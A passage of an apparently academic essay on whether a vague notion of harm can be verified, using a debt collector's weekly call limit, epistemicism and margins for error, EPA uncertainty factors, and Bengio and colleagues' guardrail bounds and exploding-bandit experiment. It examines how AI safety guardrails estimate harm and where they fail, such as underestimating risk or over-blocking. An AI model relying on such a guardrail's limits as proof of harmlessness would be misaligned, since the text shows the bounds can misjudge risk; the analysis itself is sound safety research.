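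The design thus assumes bivalence for whatever it counts as a valid statement, but it doesn't assume that anything is unknowable, and even the bivalence may be only a convenience. Suppose the Predictor spreads its confidence evenly over the cutoffs from 13 to 17. It then gives "14 calls are harmful" a probability of 40%, because two of the five cutoffs make the sentence true. An epistemicist can read the 40% as the probability of a hidden fact, while a supervaluationist can read it as the share of acceptable cutoffs on which 14 calls are harmful. Both readings fit the arithmetic, although the definition of a valid statement favours the epistemicist. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) likewise associates epistemicism with treating vagueness as a model's uncertainty about a sharp boundary.

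The probabilities also reflect doubts about what a statement means. Bengio and colleagues require that the Predictor not confidently rule out a statement's intended reading unless the data warrant it. This works well for ambiguity. If "harm" might mean distress or financial loss, the Predictor can give both readings some probability until the context settles which one the designer meant. The requirement works less well for vagueness, because the designer may never have intended any particular cutoff.

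### What the Guardrail guarantees

Bengio and colleagues don't define harm mathematically, and they let designers specify a harmful event, *H*, in natural language. They call the choice of *H* an important and very difficult normative question, and say that an *H* that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

The Guardrail estimates how much releasing an output, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of *H* (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that *H* happens to the probability that it doesn't). It withholds the output if the increase reaches a threshold, α.

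Suppose *H* is "the debtor receives a harmful number of calls this week". Another program proposes call schedules, and if the Guardrail blocks one, nobody phones that week. The Predictor again gives equal probability to each cutoff from 13 to 17. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the method replaces those probabilities with nearby values, here 1% and 99%. Compared with no calls, 12 calls leave the log-odds of *H* unchanged, 13 raise them by about 3.2 and 14 by about 4.2, using natural logarithms. If α is 1, the Guardrail allows up to 12 calls. If α is 4, it allows up to 13, and if α is 4.5, up to 14.

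The threshold is stipulated, so the Guardrail can apply it without anybody finding the cutoff for harm. But somebody has to decide how much risk to accept, and the resulting limit also depends on how the Predictor spreads its confidence. The designers could instead define *H* as "the debtor receives more than 10 calls this week", which would give the Guardrail an exact event to predict, but they would then have to justify the number 10.

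The main theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose use behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen amount. The bound is the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors with about the same error on the training objective. The second is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share within a group. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but haven't established this for specific scenarios.

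Even if both are tiny, the theorem supports only the first of the engineer's two claims. It concerns *H*, so the designers still have to justify the claim that a system that avoids *H* is harmless. It also measures the risk of *H* using the probabilities that the evidence supports, and those probabilities may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The theorem would also be little help with the debt collector, because it is about harms that require many coordinated mistakes, and a single error is enough to allow one call too many. In the paper's example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users through 100 critical turns of conversation with each, so the Guardrail has to make 10,000 errors in the same direction.

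### Unknowable and uncomputable

Young compares the limits on specifying harm to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His result limits verification, but it affects the engineer's first claim, while vagueness affects the second.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that decides which programs may run. The gatekeeper knows the exact rule, which is that a program must never perform a certain operation. It can detect a violation by watching a program run, but no correct method of checking can certify every program that obeys the rule.

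One of Pérez-Acle's examples can be adapted to debt collection. Suppose a debt collector's program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes. It makes an eighth call in a week if it finds one, and never otherwise. The program obeys the rule "never more than 7 calls a week" if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction "computational, not informational". "More than 7 calls" has no borderline cases here, and the difficulty is predicting what the program will do.

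The engineer with a limit of 14 has the opposite problem. Her program is simple enough that she can prove everything about how often it phones, but she can't find out whether 14 calls are harmless. Faster computers wouldn't help. If "harmful" has a single cutoff, there are only 42 ways to classify the numbers from 0 to 40, including the one on which none is harmful. Anybody could write a short program for each classification, and one of those programs would be right about every number. So "harmful" is computable over this range, although nobody can know which program computes it.

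Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, suggest that epistemicists could use uncomputable numbers to illustrate an unknowable cutoff. Their example is a Specker sequence, a rising sequence of numbers that a program can generate but whose limit no program can compute. However long the program has been running, the sequence may still make a large jump. They compare this to Williamson's idea that meaning depends chaotically on use.

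They think the comparison suits continuous quantities better than separate steps. A cutoff at a whole number of calls has a finite description, so they find it hard to see why nobody could know it, even in principle. An epistemicist can reply that nobody can find out that 15 is the cutoff, even though anyone can write the number down.

The comparison also has a problem with continuous quantities. Suppose harm began at the limit of a Specker sequence on a scale of distress. We could confirm that a lower level, such as 0.3, was harmless by computing terms of the sequence until one exceeded 0.3. Given enough time, we could confirm any such level, however close to the cutoff. Epistemicists believe that no method can confirm the harmless cases closest to the cutoff, so an uncomputable limit would leave more knowable than their view allows.

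*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects other computational limits on safety, including a result that no algorithm can always decide whether a sufficiently expressive system's next action will cause harm. Proving such a result requires an exact definition of harm, so the result can't be due to the vagueness of the word. Pérez-Acle describes his forbidden operation as a specified event, "not a model of harm".

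He also shows that a gatekeeper can enforce the rule by admitting only programs of a kind it can check, such as those that test a counter before every call. It will reject some programs that would have obeyed the rule, but it can prove that every program it admits does obey. An engineer who chooses a limit of 7 similarly rules out some harmless weeks, but she can't prove that 7 calls are harmless. She can know this only from how such weeks affect people.

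## Whether margins for error justify verifying against a stricter boundary

Most engineers would rather verify a limit of 7 calls a week than one of 14, and margins for error seem to justify this preference.

1. The program should place *n* calls a week only if the engineer knows that *n* calls are harmless.
2. She knows that *n* calls are harmless only if slightly more calls, up to *n* plus some margin, are harmless too.
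3. So the program should never come within that margin of a harmful number.
4. So she should verify the program against a stricter boundary, set back from the cutoff by at least the margin.

Premise 2 states the narrower margin principle in terms of calls. If the smallest harmful number is 15, and people could easily have used "harmful" so that it started to apply 2 calls earlier, then the margin is 2 and the highest limit this argument allows is 12. Under that usage, "harmful" would have applied to 13 calls but not to 12.

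### Acting only on what one knows

Premise 1 is a rule about how to act, and it doesn't follow from epistemicism. An epistemicist could instead hold that the program should place *n* calls only if they are harmless, whether or not anybody knows it. An engineer who set the limit at 14 would then have done the right thing by luck. Or the epistemicist could weigh the chance of harm against the benefits of calling, which requires probabilities rather than knowledge.

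The rule has some appeal, because someone who drops a sack of rubble off a roof without checking the pavement has done something wrong even if nobody was there. But a person who drives to work doesn't know that she will harm nobody on the way, and few people think she should stay at home. The rule is most plausible when someone knows of a harmless alternative and would lose little by taking it. The debt collector's program has such an alternative if not phoning is harmless, as we have assumed so far.

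Engineers who reject hidden cutoffs can still want a stricter boundary. A supervaluationist who wants the program to place only a truly harmless number of calls will also stop at 12, because 13 calls are harmful on one of the acceptable cutoffs.

### A margin is not enough for knowledge

Suppose the engineer picks 7 because it is her lucky number, and has never thought about what the calls do to anyone. Seven calls would be harmless wherever the cutoff could easily have been, so her limit has plenty of margin, but she doesn't know that it is harmless. Premise 2 gives a necessary condition for knowledge, but a limit can meet that condition without anyone knowing that the limit is harmless.

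In *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness*, Magidor makes the same point about definiteness, the property a sentence has when it isn't borderline. Whatever we know is definite, but some precisely stated mathematical truths are definite even though nobody knows them.

Magidor's main example, adapted to the debt collector, is the sentence "'Harmful' refers to receiving 15 or more calls a week". Nobody knows that this is true, but she counts it as definite, developing an idea of John Hawthorne's. If people had used "harmful" a little differently, the sentence would have meant the same but might have been false, because the facts about the word would have been different. Williamson disagrees, because he thinks the word "refers" is itself vague.

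If Magidor is right, definite premises can entail a borderline conclusion. For example, it could be definite that "harmful" refers to receiving 15 or more calls. It is also definite that if "harmful" refers to that, then 15 or more calls are harmful and fewer are not. Together, these premises entail that harm starts at exactly 15 calls, which is a borderline claim. An engineer who checks that each premise of her safety argument is definite would therefore still have to check the conclusion separately.

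She also can't follow step 4. To set a limit below the cutoff by the margin, she would have to know both numbers, and she knows neither. If the margin were 8 rather than 2, even a limit of 7 would be too high, since 14 minus 8 is 6. The argument therefore gives her no way to choose between 5, 7 and 10. She can only look for a number of calls that she has good reason to think harmless. For example, she might find evidence that people who get 7 calls a week sleep and work as well as people who get none. If she finds such a number, it will have enough margin, because otherwise she wouldn't know that it was harmless. But she will have set the limit using that evidence, not by subtracting a margin from the cutoff.

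### Knowing that one knows

Suppose the engineer has excellent evidence and knows everything about harmless weeks that a margin of 2 allows. She then knows that 12 calls are harmless. Does she know that she knows it?

1. Suppose she does. Her knowledge that she knows needs a margin too, so she must still know that 12 calls are harmless in every case that is similar enough.
2. In one of those cases, people use "harmful" slightly differently and the smallest harmful number is 13.
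3. To know in that case that 12 calls are harmless, she would need 14 calls to be harmless there as well. They aren't, so she wouldn't know.
4. This contradicts step 1, so she doesn't know that she knows.

The KK principle, that if you know something, you know that you know it, fails here. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, the principle would make knowledge "luminous", meaning that nobody could have it without being in a position to know that she had it. There are powerful arguments that other mental states are not luminous.

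The same reasoning applies to higher levels of knowledge, and each level lowers the limit by another 2 calls. The cutoff could easily have been 13, and if it had been, it could easily have been 11, although it couldn't easily have been 11 as things are. For *k* levels of knowledge, *n* can be at most 14 − 2*k*.

| Weekly limit | Levels of knowledge that it is harmless |
|---|---|
| 14 | none |
| 12 | 1: she knows it |
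| 10 | 2: she knows that she knows it |
| 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 7 |

Three levels require a limit of 8 or less and four require 6 or less, so a limit of 7 allows three levels but not four.

The bottom row looks wrong, because it is hard to believe that anyone's levels of knowledge about a collector who never phones are limited. An epistemicist could say that the margin varies, and that a word that applied even to not phoning would be too different from "harmful" to count. Zero calls could then have unlimited levels, but the formula would no longer hold for every number of calls.

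A person can know something and be far from knowing that she knows it. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, describes models in which a person knows something although it is almost certain, on her own evidence, that she doesn't. Suppose the woman who judges the size of a crowd to within 100 is looking at 1,000 people and knows as much as her margin allows, which is that there are between 900 and 1,100. She would know this only if there were exactly 1,000. With 1,001 people, for example, she couldn't have ruled out 1,101. If she treats the 201 numbers from 900 to 1,100 as equally likely, the chance that she knows this is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%.

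The debt collector's version is milder. If the engineer spreads her confidence evenly over cutoffs from 13 to 17 and knows that the margin is 2, she will be 60% confident that she knows 12 calls to be harmless, because three of the five cutoffs (15, 16 and 17) leave a large enough margin. She will be certain that she knows 10 calls to be harmless.

### How many levels a safety case needs

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The number of levels of knowledge in a safety case matters little to the debtor. In our example, neither a limit of 14 nor a limit of 7 harms her.

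The engineer has more reason to care. If she signs a statement that she knows the limit is harmless, and people should only state what they know, then she has to know that she knows this. That would lower her limit from 12 calls to 10.

She might also think that she should follow only rules she can know she is following. At 12 calls she complies with Premise 1 but can't know that she does. So she adopts a stricter rule, to place *n* calls only if she knows that she knows they are harmless, which lowers the limit to 10. But at 10 calls she can't know that she is complying with the stricter rule. The same reasoning then calls for a still stricter rule, with no natural stopping point, and if the margin never shrinks, even a program that never phones fails at the eighth level.

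She has to stop adding levels somewhere, and one level is the most defensible choice if the aim is only to protect the debtor. Every further level rules out 2 calls that would have done no harm. Giving up those calls may be worthwhile if it lets her make a statement she can stand behind, but she should count them as given up for assurance, not for extra protection.

### A robot that knows its own sensor

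The computer scientist Joseph Halpern doubts that inexact knowledge has to work this way. In *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (2018), he imagines a robot that measures how sweet a cup of coffee is. Its sensor reads 0 for 0 to 9 grains of sugar, 1 for 10 to 19 grains, and so on, but it can miscount by up to 4 grains. A reading of 2 is therefore possible with 16 grains, which the sensor may count as 20, but not with 15, which it can count as 19 at most.

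Suppose the cup has 16 grains, the reading is 2, and the robot knows how its sensor works. The robot can then work out that there are at least 16 grains, so it knows that there aren't 15, although 15 is only one grain away from the truth. This conflicts with an assumption in Williamson's argument, that if there are exactly *n* people in a crowd, the observer doesn't know that there aren't exactly *n* − 1. The robot also knows what its reading is, so it knows that it knows there aren't 15.

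An engineer could be like this robot. Suppose her estimate of where harm begins is never off by more than one call, and she knows this. The true cutoff is 15, so her estimate may be 14, 15 or 16. If it is 16, she can infer that the cutoff is at least 15, so she knows that 14 calls are harmless. On Williamson's view, nobody can know that. She also knows that she knows it, and so on for any number of levels.

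Halpern's reply is convincing for robots and crowds, where someone can check the instrument. A manufacturer, for example, can test a sweetness sensor on cups with weighed amounts of sugar. The engineer's sense of harm can't be tested this way because nobody has an independent way to find the cutoff. For "harmful", then, the reply shows only that the KK principle could survive if people somehow knew how accurate their judgments were.

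Halpern also rejects the hidden cutoff. He thinks that whether a cup is sweet or a man is thin depends partly on the state of the person judging. His reply about the sensor doesn't depend on this, since the number of grains in a cup is as objective as the number of people in a crowd.

Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, raises a different objection to Williamson's argument, that a margin for error describes what someone learns from one inexact observation, not everything she knows afterwards. Cohen thinks the observer can use her knowledge of the margin at most once after each observation, so she can't apply it repeatedly to reach a contradiction. This seems right for the woman at the window, who looked once. It is harder to apply to the engineer, who never observed the cutoff and whose margin comes from how other people might have talked.

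Even in Halpern's model, the extra margins reappear when several people are involved. If the engineer perceives the cutoff as 14, she can infer only that it is at least 13, so she knows that up to 12 calls are harmless but not that 13 are. A lender that doesn't know what she will perceive, and wants a limit she is guaranteed to recognise as harmless, must therefore choose 12 or less. This is 2 calls below the largest harmless number, although her error is at most 1. Halpern derives the same doubling for height. If estimates of a man's height can be off by some amount, an observer is guaranteed to report that he is tall only if he exceeds the threshold by at least twice that amount. Williamson's margin model predicts the same condition for the man to be clearly tall.

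Suppose an auditor with a similar sense of harm has to recognise that the engineer is guaranteed to recognise the limit as harmless. Unless the two talk to each other, that lowers the highest usable limit by another 2 calls, to 10. A regulator who has to recognise the same thing about the auditor lowers it to 8. So a limit of 7 would be enough for an engineer, an auditor and a regulator, but not for a fourth person checking the regulator. This is a better reason to want several levels than the idea that one person should know that she knows that she knows, and it is also a reason for the people involved to talk to each other.

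### Borderline cases of borderline cases

Using only definitely harmless numbers of calls doesn't seem to avoid the engineer's problem, because "definitely harmless" also seems vague. Zero calls are definitely harmless and 14 are not, yet no single call seems to make the difference. This is another sorites, and an epistemicist will again answer that there is a hidden cutoff, in our example between 12 and 13 calls. Vagueness about where the borderline cases begin is called higher-order vagueness.

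A word is second-order vague if it is vague which cases are definite, third-order vague if it is vague which cases are definitely definite, and so on. In 1999 Williamson argued that a word can be vague without being second-order vague, but that if it is second-order vague, it is vague at every higher order too. His argument assumes that if one way of using the word is similar enough to another to matter, the reverse is also true. Given this, "definitely harmless" is equivalent to a more complicated phrase with three "definitely"s. If the complicated phrase is precise, the simple one is too, so a word that is precise at a higher order is also precise at the second.

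Mahtani questions the assumption in *Can vagueness cut out at any order*, because "similar enough" is vague too. If people had used our words a little differently, "definitely" might also have been easier or harder to satisfy. Suppose that with the cutoff at 15 the margin is 2, so a cutoff of 13 is near enough to matter. If the cutoff had been 13, the margin might have been only 1, and 15 would have been too far away. Mahtani compares this to asking two neighbours whether they live near each other. One may say yes while the other, who has a stricter idea of "near", says no.

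Variation in the margin also affects the number of levels. If the margin is 1 when the cutoff is 13 and 2 otherwise, the engineer can know that she knows 11 calls are harmless, not just 10. Since nobody knows how the margin varies, nobody can tell how many levels a limit of 7 allows.

Some philosophers doubt that higher-order vagueness makes sense at all. In *Higher-Order Vagueness*, Bolton (2018) discusses several paradoxes meant to derive a contradiction from it, and offers a new one that needs fewer assumptions. He also argues that Susanne Bobzien's view, on which cases fall into just three large groups, is implausible and possibly inconsistent. He concludes that we should stop defining vagueness by borderline cases and unknowable boundaries. On his view, roughly, a word is vague only if competent speakers won't necessarily agree on where to apply it, where to deny it and where to say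 something else as the cases gradually change.

Halpern thinks higher-order vagueness looks puzzling partly because people put one "definitely" in front of another. In his logic, anything definitely red is also definitely definitely red, so the second "definitely" adds nothing. He suggests asking instead whether a person would definitely report that something is definitely red. The answer can be no even when the thing is definitely red. The engineer and her auditor faced this kind of question.

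The engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute. Higher-order vagueness stops her from finding the highest limit that is definitely harmless, but she can still choose a number well below it. If everyone who has looked at the evidence agrees that 5 calls a week are harmless, she can use 5 without knowing whether the highest definitely harmless limit is 11 or 12. Choosing 5 rather than 4 will still be a stipulation.

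### When neither side is safe

Making fewer calls can also harm a debtor, because she may not hear something she needs to know about her debt. In a CFPB example, a collector talks to a debtor on a Friday and would normally have to wait a week before phoning again. On Monday the collector learns that her payment has failed and that the creditor will charge a late fee unless she pays by Tuesday. A call to warn her breaks the limit, but the CFPB accepts the warning as a factor that may rebut the presumption of a violation.

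Suppose instead that fewer than 3 calls a week is harmful neglect, because the debtor misses deadlines and offers, and that 5 or more is harmful pestering. Only 3 or 4 calls are then harmless. Suppose also that each cutoff could easily have been up to 2 calls higher or lower.

- To be sure of avoiding neglect, the program must place at least 5 calls, because the smallest number that isn't neglect could easily have been 5.
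- To be sure of avoiding pestering, it must place at most 2 calls, because pestering could easily have started at 3.

No number is both at least 5 and at most 2, so nobody can know that any number of calls is harmless. Premise 1 then rules out every number, including 0, although 3 and 4 are harmless and the program has to do something. With a margin of 2 on each side, she can know that a number is harmless only if there are at least five harmless numbers in a row. If 3 to 7 calls were harmless, 5 would be the only number she could know to be harmless.

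The engineer could use a weaker rule: avoid whatever she knows to be harmful. That rules out 0 calls and anything from 7 up, but leaves 1 to 6. To choose among those, she needs to know which mistake would be worse and how likely each one is, and she can't learn either from the margins. She also has to rewrite her specification, since a program that never phones would satisfy a limit of 4 calls.

These numbers are invented, but the CFPB faced a real conflict of this kind when it proposed a limit of seven calls a week in 2019. The Federal Register (2020) summarises the comments it received. Consumers and their advocates expected up to seven calls a week to cause stress, anxiety, lost sleep and poorer work. Collectors and creditors said that fewer calls would leave borrowers with more interest and fees, worse credit records and more lawsuits, because borrowers would miss the chance to agree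 on a repayment plan. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and these are comments rather than measurements, but the harms they describe are recognisable.

### The seven-call rule as a stricter boundary

Regulation F, the federal rule that contains the seven-call presumption, looks like a stricter boundary for harassment. The comments on the rule show how hard it would have been to set such a boundary by finding a cutoff and subtracting a margin. Some commenters said courts had found as few as three to six calls a week harassing. Industry commenters replied that courts had found more than seven attempts in seven days not to be harassing. One trade group cited a member that needed 20 attempts on average to reach a person, and one debt collector put the figure at 50 to 75. Many consumers wanted a limit of two or three. A commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission argued that each further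 call is less useful to the debtor, who is less likely to answer, but more useful to the collector because it adds to the debtor's stress. The commissioner thought that by the sixth or seventh call, the effect is mostly harassment.

The CFPB originally proposed a strict limit, under which seven calls would always comply with the rule and eight would always violate it. The final version made compliance and violation rebuttable presumptions instead, and these remain in the 2025 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The limit therefore determines who has to produce evidence, and nobody has to claim that seven calls are known to be harmless. For example, a debtor's earlier request not to be contacted again can count against a collector who stays within the limit.

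Facts that the number leaves out can therefore rebut a presumption, but they affect a verified cap only if the engineer writes them into the specification. A program with an unconditional ban on calls in the week after a conversation could not call the debtor in the CFPB's example, who would then have to pay the late fee.

The limit also applies to each debt separately. The Federal Register records a complaint from consumer advocates that a collector with seven of a person's accounts could place 49 calls a week under the proposed strict line and be immune. They asked that staying within the line create only a presumption of compliance, and the final rule does this. In our example, a person with two debts could get 14 calls a week within the limit, and a person with three could get 21, which is harmful if calls about several debts add up in the same way. The program would then harm some of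 the people it phones, even if an engineer had correctly verified that it keeps to seven calls per debt.

### Dividing a dose by ten

Toxicologists also set exact limits well below the highest dose they think is harmless, and they have a standard method for deciding how far below. *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002), by a technical panel of the US Environmental Protection Agency, reviews this method. Assessors often start with a no-effect dose, the highest dose at which a study found no adverse effect. They then divide it by uncertainty factors, generally of 10 each, to get a reference dose for people.

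There are five standard reasons for a factor:

- some people are more sensitive than others;
- the study used animals;
- the study was short, but people may be exposed for a lifetime;
- even the lowest dose in the study had an effect, so nobody found a no-effect dose;
- some kinds of study are missing, such as studies of effects on reproduction.

Suppose a lifetime study found no adverse effect in rats given 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 10 for differences between rats and humans, and by 10 again for differences between people, gives a reference dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. If the study had lasted only a few months, another factor of 10 would reduce this to 0.05.

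Assessors can use 3 in place of 10 when they have some relevant information. The panel recommended that the combined factor never exceed 3,000. It advised against setting a reference dose if four or more of the five areas each need a full factor of 10, because the evidence is then probably too poor. FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, also describes EPA practice as using factors of 10 or 3, with a total reduction of between 10 and 3,000 times.

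This method avoids one problem with the argument from margins, because toxicologists measure back from a tested dose and don't need to know where harm begins. But the starting point depends partly on which doses the experimenters chose. If researchers studying debt collection tested 5, 10 and 20 calls a week and found an effect only at 20, their no-effect number would be 10, even if 14 calls were also harmless.

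Dividing also lowers the limit much more than subtracting 2 does. Dividing a no-effect number of 10 calls a week by a single factor of 10, to allow for differences between debtors, gives a limit of one. Such a limit might be reasonable for a pollutant that nobody needs, but it would guarantee harm if fewer than 3 calls a week is neglect.

The factors are not just arbitrary caution, because assessors can revise them. The EPA panel found that for 13 of 346 reference doses, assessors had reduced the usual factor of 10 for differences between people. For a few substances, including nitrate, they reduced it to 1 because they had detailed evidence about the vulnerability of infants. The data already covered the people most at risk, so assessors had less reason to make a further allowance for them.

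### What more data could change

The EPA panel distinguishes uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from variability, which is a real difference between people. In its example, a risk assessor may be certain that people drink different amounts of water and still not know how much the amounts vary. Collecting more data can often reduce the uncertainty, and it can improve estimates of the variability but can't eliminate it.

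The engineer faces both uncertainty and variation among debtors. She may not know how much sleep a typical debtor loses at 12 calls a week, but she could find out from a good study. Some debtors also lose far more sleep than others. A study can't remove that variation, though it could help her set a lower limit for the people who suffer most.

Her ignorance of the cutoff is a different kind, because no sleep study could tell her how much lost sleep amounts to harm. Toxicologists have the same difficulty with the word "adverse", and they must decide what counts as an adverse effect before they can say a dose has none. None of the five uncertainty factors allows for the vagueness of that word.

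So if the engineer chose 7 because she wasn't sure what 10 calls a week do to people, better data could justify raising the limit to 10. If the epistemicist in our example is right about the margin, more data could eventually justify raising it as far as 12, but no amount would let her know that 13 or 14 calls are harmless, even though they are.

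## Probability bounds as an alternative to fixed margins

A builder can't know how strong next winter's worst storm will be, but she can estimate the chances and compare the cost of a stronger roof with the cost of losing one. An engineer who believes "harmful" has a hidden cutoff could treat that cutoff the same way. She would give each possible cutoff a credence (a degree of confidence from 0 to 100%), estimate the stakes, and choose the limit with the best expected result. She wouldn't have to know that her limit is harmless, which the knowledge-based argument for a stricter boundary does require.

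### Letting the stakes set the limit

Suppose the engineer, like the Predictor in the earlier example, gives equal credence to each cutoff from 13 to 17. Then 13 calls have a 20% chance of being harmful, 14 have a 40% chance, and so on up to 100% at 17. Suppose also that each call adds 1 unit of value and a harmful week subtracts *L*. If the program always uses its full limit, a limit of *n* has an expected value of *n* minus *L* times the chance that *n* calls are harmful.

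| Weekly limit | Chance of harm | Expected value if *L* = 3 | If *L* = 5 | If *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 13 | 20% | 12.4 | 12 | 11 |
| 14 | 40% | 12.8 | 12 | 10 |
| 15 | 60% | 13.2 | 12 | 9 |
| 16 | 80% | 13.6 | 12 | 8 |
| 17 | 100% | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Each call from the 13th to the 17th adds 1 in value and 0.2 × *L* in expected loss. If *L* is more than 5, she should stop at 12. If *L* is less than 5, each of these calls is worth making, so she has no reason to stop inside the borderline area.

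The table ends at 17 because, in this calculation, calls after the 17th add nothing to the expected loss. A harmful week counts as a loss of *L* however many calls it contains. If *L* is 10, a limit of 40 has an expected value of 30, which is higher than that of a limit of 12. To avoid this result, the engineer has to ban weeks that she knows are harmful or let the loss rise with the number of calls.

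The best limit also depends on how she spreads her credence. If she thinks 15 is the most likely cutoff and gives the five cutoffs 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, then with *L* at 6 the best limit is 13, with an expected value of 12.4. With equal credences and the same stakes, the best limit was 12.

High stakes can even justify the limit of 7. Suppose she assigns a probability of 1% to each cutoff from 8 to 12 and 19% to each from 13 to 17. Each call from the 8th to the 12th then adds 1 in value and 0.01 × *L* in expected loss, so she should stop at 7 if *L* is more than 100. She can use this calculation to choose between 5, 7 and 10, which she couldn't do with margins for error. The result depends heavily on the 1%, though. A colleague who assigns only 0.1% to each of those low cutoffs would stop at 7 only if *L* were more than 1,000, and no record of calls or lost sleep could show which of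 them has the better credences.

Probabilities also help when too few calls can do harm as well as too many. In the earlier example of neglect and pestering, margins ruled out every number of calls. Suppose that the smallest number that isn't neglect is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5, and that pestering is equally likely to start anywhere from 3 to 7. Two calls then have a 60% chance of being neglect and no chance of being pestering, while five calls have no chance of being neglect and a 60% chance of being pestering. If only these harms matter, the best limit is 2 when pestering is worse, 5 when neglect is worse, and any number from 2 to 5 when they are equally bad.

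An unknown cutoff differs from ordinary risk in how harm is distributed across people, and expected values don't show this. Suppose the program places 13 calls a week to each of 1,000 debtors just like the one in our example. The expected number of people harmed is 200. If the doubt were about how sensitive each person is, and their sensitivities were independent, roughly 200 people would be harmed. But the doubt is about where one word starts to apply, so there is a 20% chance that the program harms all 1,000 and an 80% chance that it harms nobody. A regulator who worries most about the worst outcome might reject a limit of 13 even if the expected values favoured it.

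### The most cautious plausible theory

Yoshua Bengio, who helped design Scientist AI, had already worked on a way to bound the chance of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) represents harm as a variable *H*, which is 1 if an action does harm and 0 if it doesn't. Each theory predicts what a program will observe and gives a probability that *H* is 1 for any proposed action. Developers don't need a formula for harm, but they do need a process that produces data about it. The paper leaves that process to future work.

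The program starts by giving each theory a prior weight. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. These are the posterior weights.

Bengio and colleagues explain the next step by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' predictions may underestimate the danger, because the correct member may be in the minority. The committee can rule this out by adopting the highest prediction of harm. But real theories are not equally plausible, and somebody can always invent a far-fetched theory on which an action is disastrous, so the method has to take each theory's plausibility into account.

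Suppose three theories give the following chances that a proposed action does harm.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The weighted average is 5.6%. The first of the paper's two main bounds is instead the chance of harm under the theory with the highest product of weight and chance of harm. That theory is B here, so the bound is 10%. This is high enough if A or B is true, but too low if C is.

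The bound holds once the true theory has the largest weight. The cautious theory has the highest product of weight, *w*, and chance of harm, *h*, so *w*(cautious) × *h*(cautious) is at least *w*(true) × *h*(true). Since *w*(true) is at least *w*(cautious), *w*(true) × *h*(cautious) is also at least *w*(true) × *h*(true). Dividing by *w*(true) shows that the cautious theory's chance of harm is at least as high as the true theory's.

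Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually gets the largest weight, assuming that the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution, that no two theories make exactly the same predictions about observations, and that the true theory has some prior weight. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes.

The second bound needs only the last of these assumptions. The program ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. With α at 0.2, the program keeps A and B and drops C, so the bound is 10%. Lowering α to 0.05 keeps all three and raises the bound to 20%.

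This works because the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior weight is at most δ. So if α is less than δ times that prior weight, the program has at least a 1 − δ chance of never dropping the true theory, in which case the bound holds at every step. For example, if the true theory's prior weight is 20% and the engineer wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.01.

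### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of features determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each pull adds random noise. The agent knows the arms' features but not the list, so it starts with equal credence in all 1,024 possible lists and learns from its rewards. It tends to choose arms with high expected rewards.

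If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent is therefore drawn towards the most dangerous arms, which is meant to imitate cases where a user's aim, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. Before each pull, a guardrail rejects every arm whose estimated chance of explosion is above a limit *C*, and if it rejects all ten, the episode ends.

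The experiment compared guardrails based on the two bounds with one that used the weighted average and one that was given the true theory, which the others lacked. Each ran for 10,000 episodes at several values of *C*.

The cheating guardrail almost entirely prevented explosions when *C* was small enough, but not when *C* was 10%. Taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion, even if the risk is estimated correctly. The averaging guardrail also prevented explosions at small values of *C* and allowed many at larger ones. It generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

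The guardrail based on the second bound rejected few arms when α was close to 1, and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, even at larger values of *C*, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the averaging guardrail. The guardrail based on the first bound was about as cautious as the second guardrail with a low α, although the experiment didn't meet the first bound's assumptions.

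The theorem gives useful confidence only when α is very small. Each hidden list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. With larger values, the bound still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous arms. When an arm's true chance of exploding was 50%, the guardrails with a high α usually underestimated that chance. Bengio and colleagues include the need to limit excessive caution among their open problems.

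### What the bound does with an unknown cutoff

We can apply this to the debt collector with five theories that agree about everything anyone could observe, including the calls, the lost sleep and the complaints. They differ only in the number of calls at which "harmful" starts to apply, which ranges from 13 to 17, and each has an initial weight of 20%.

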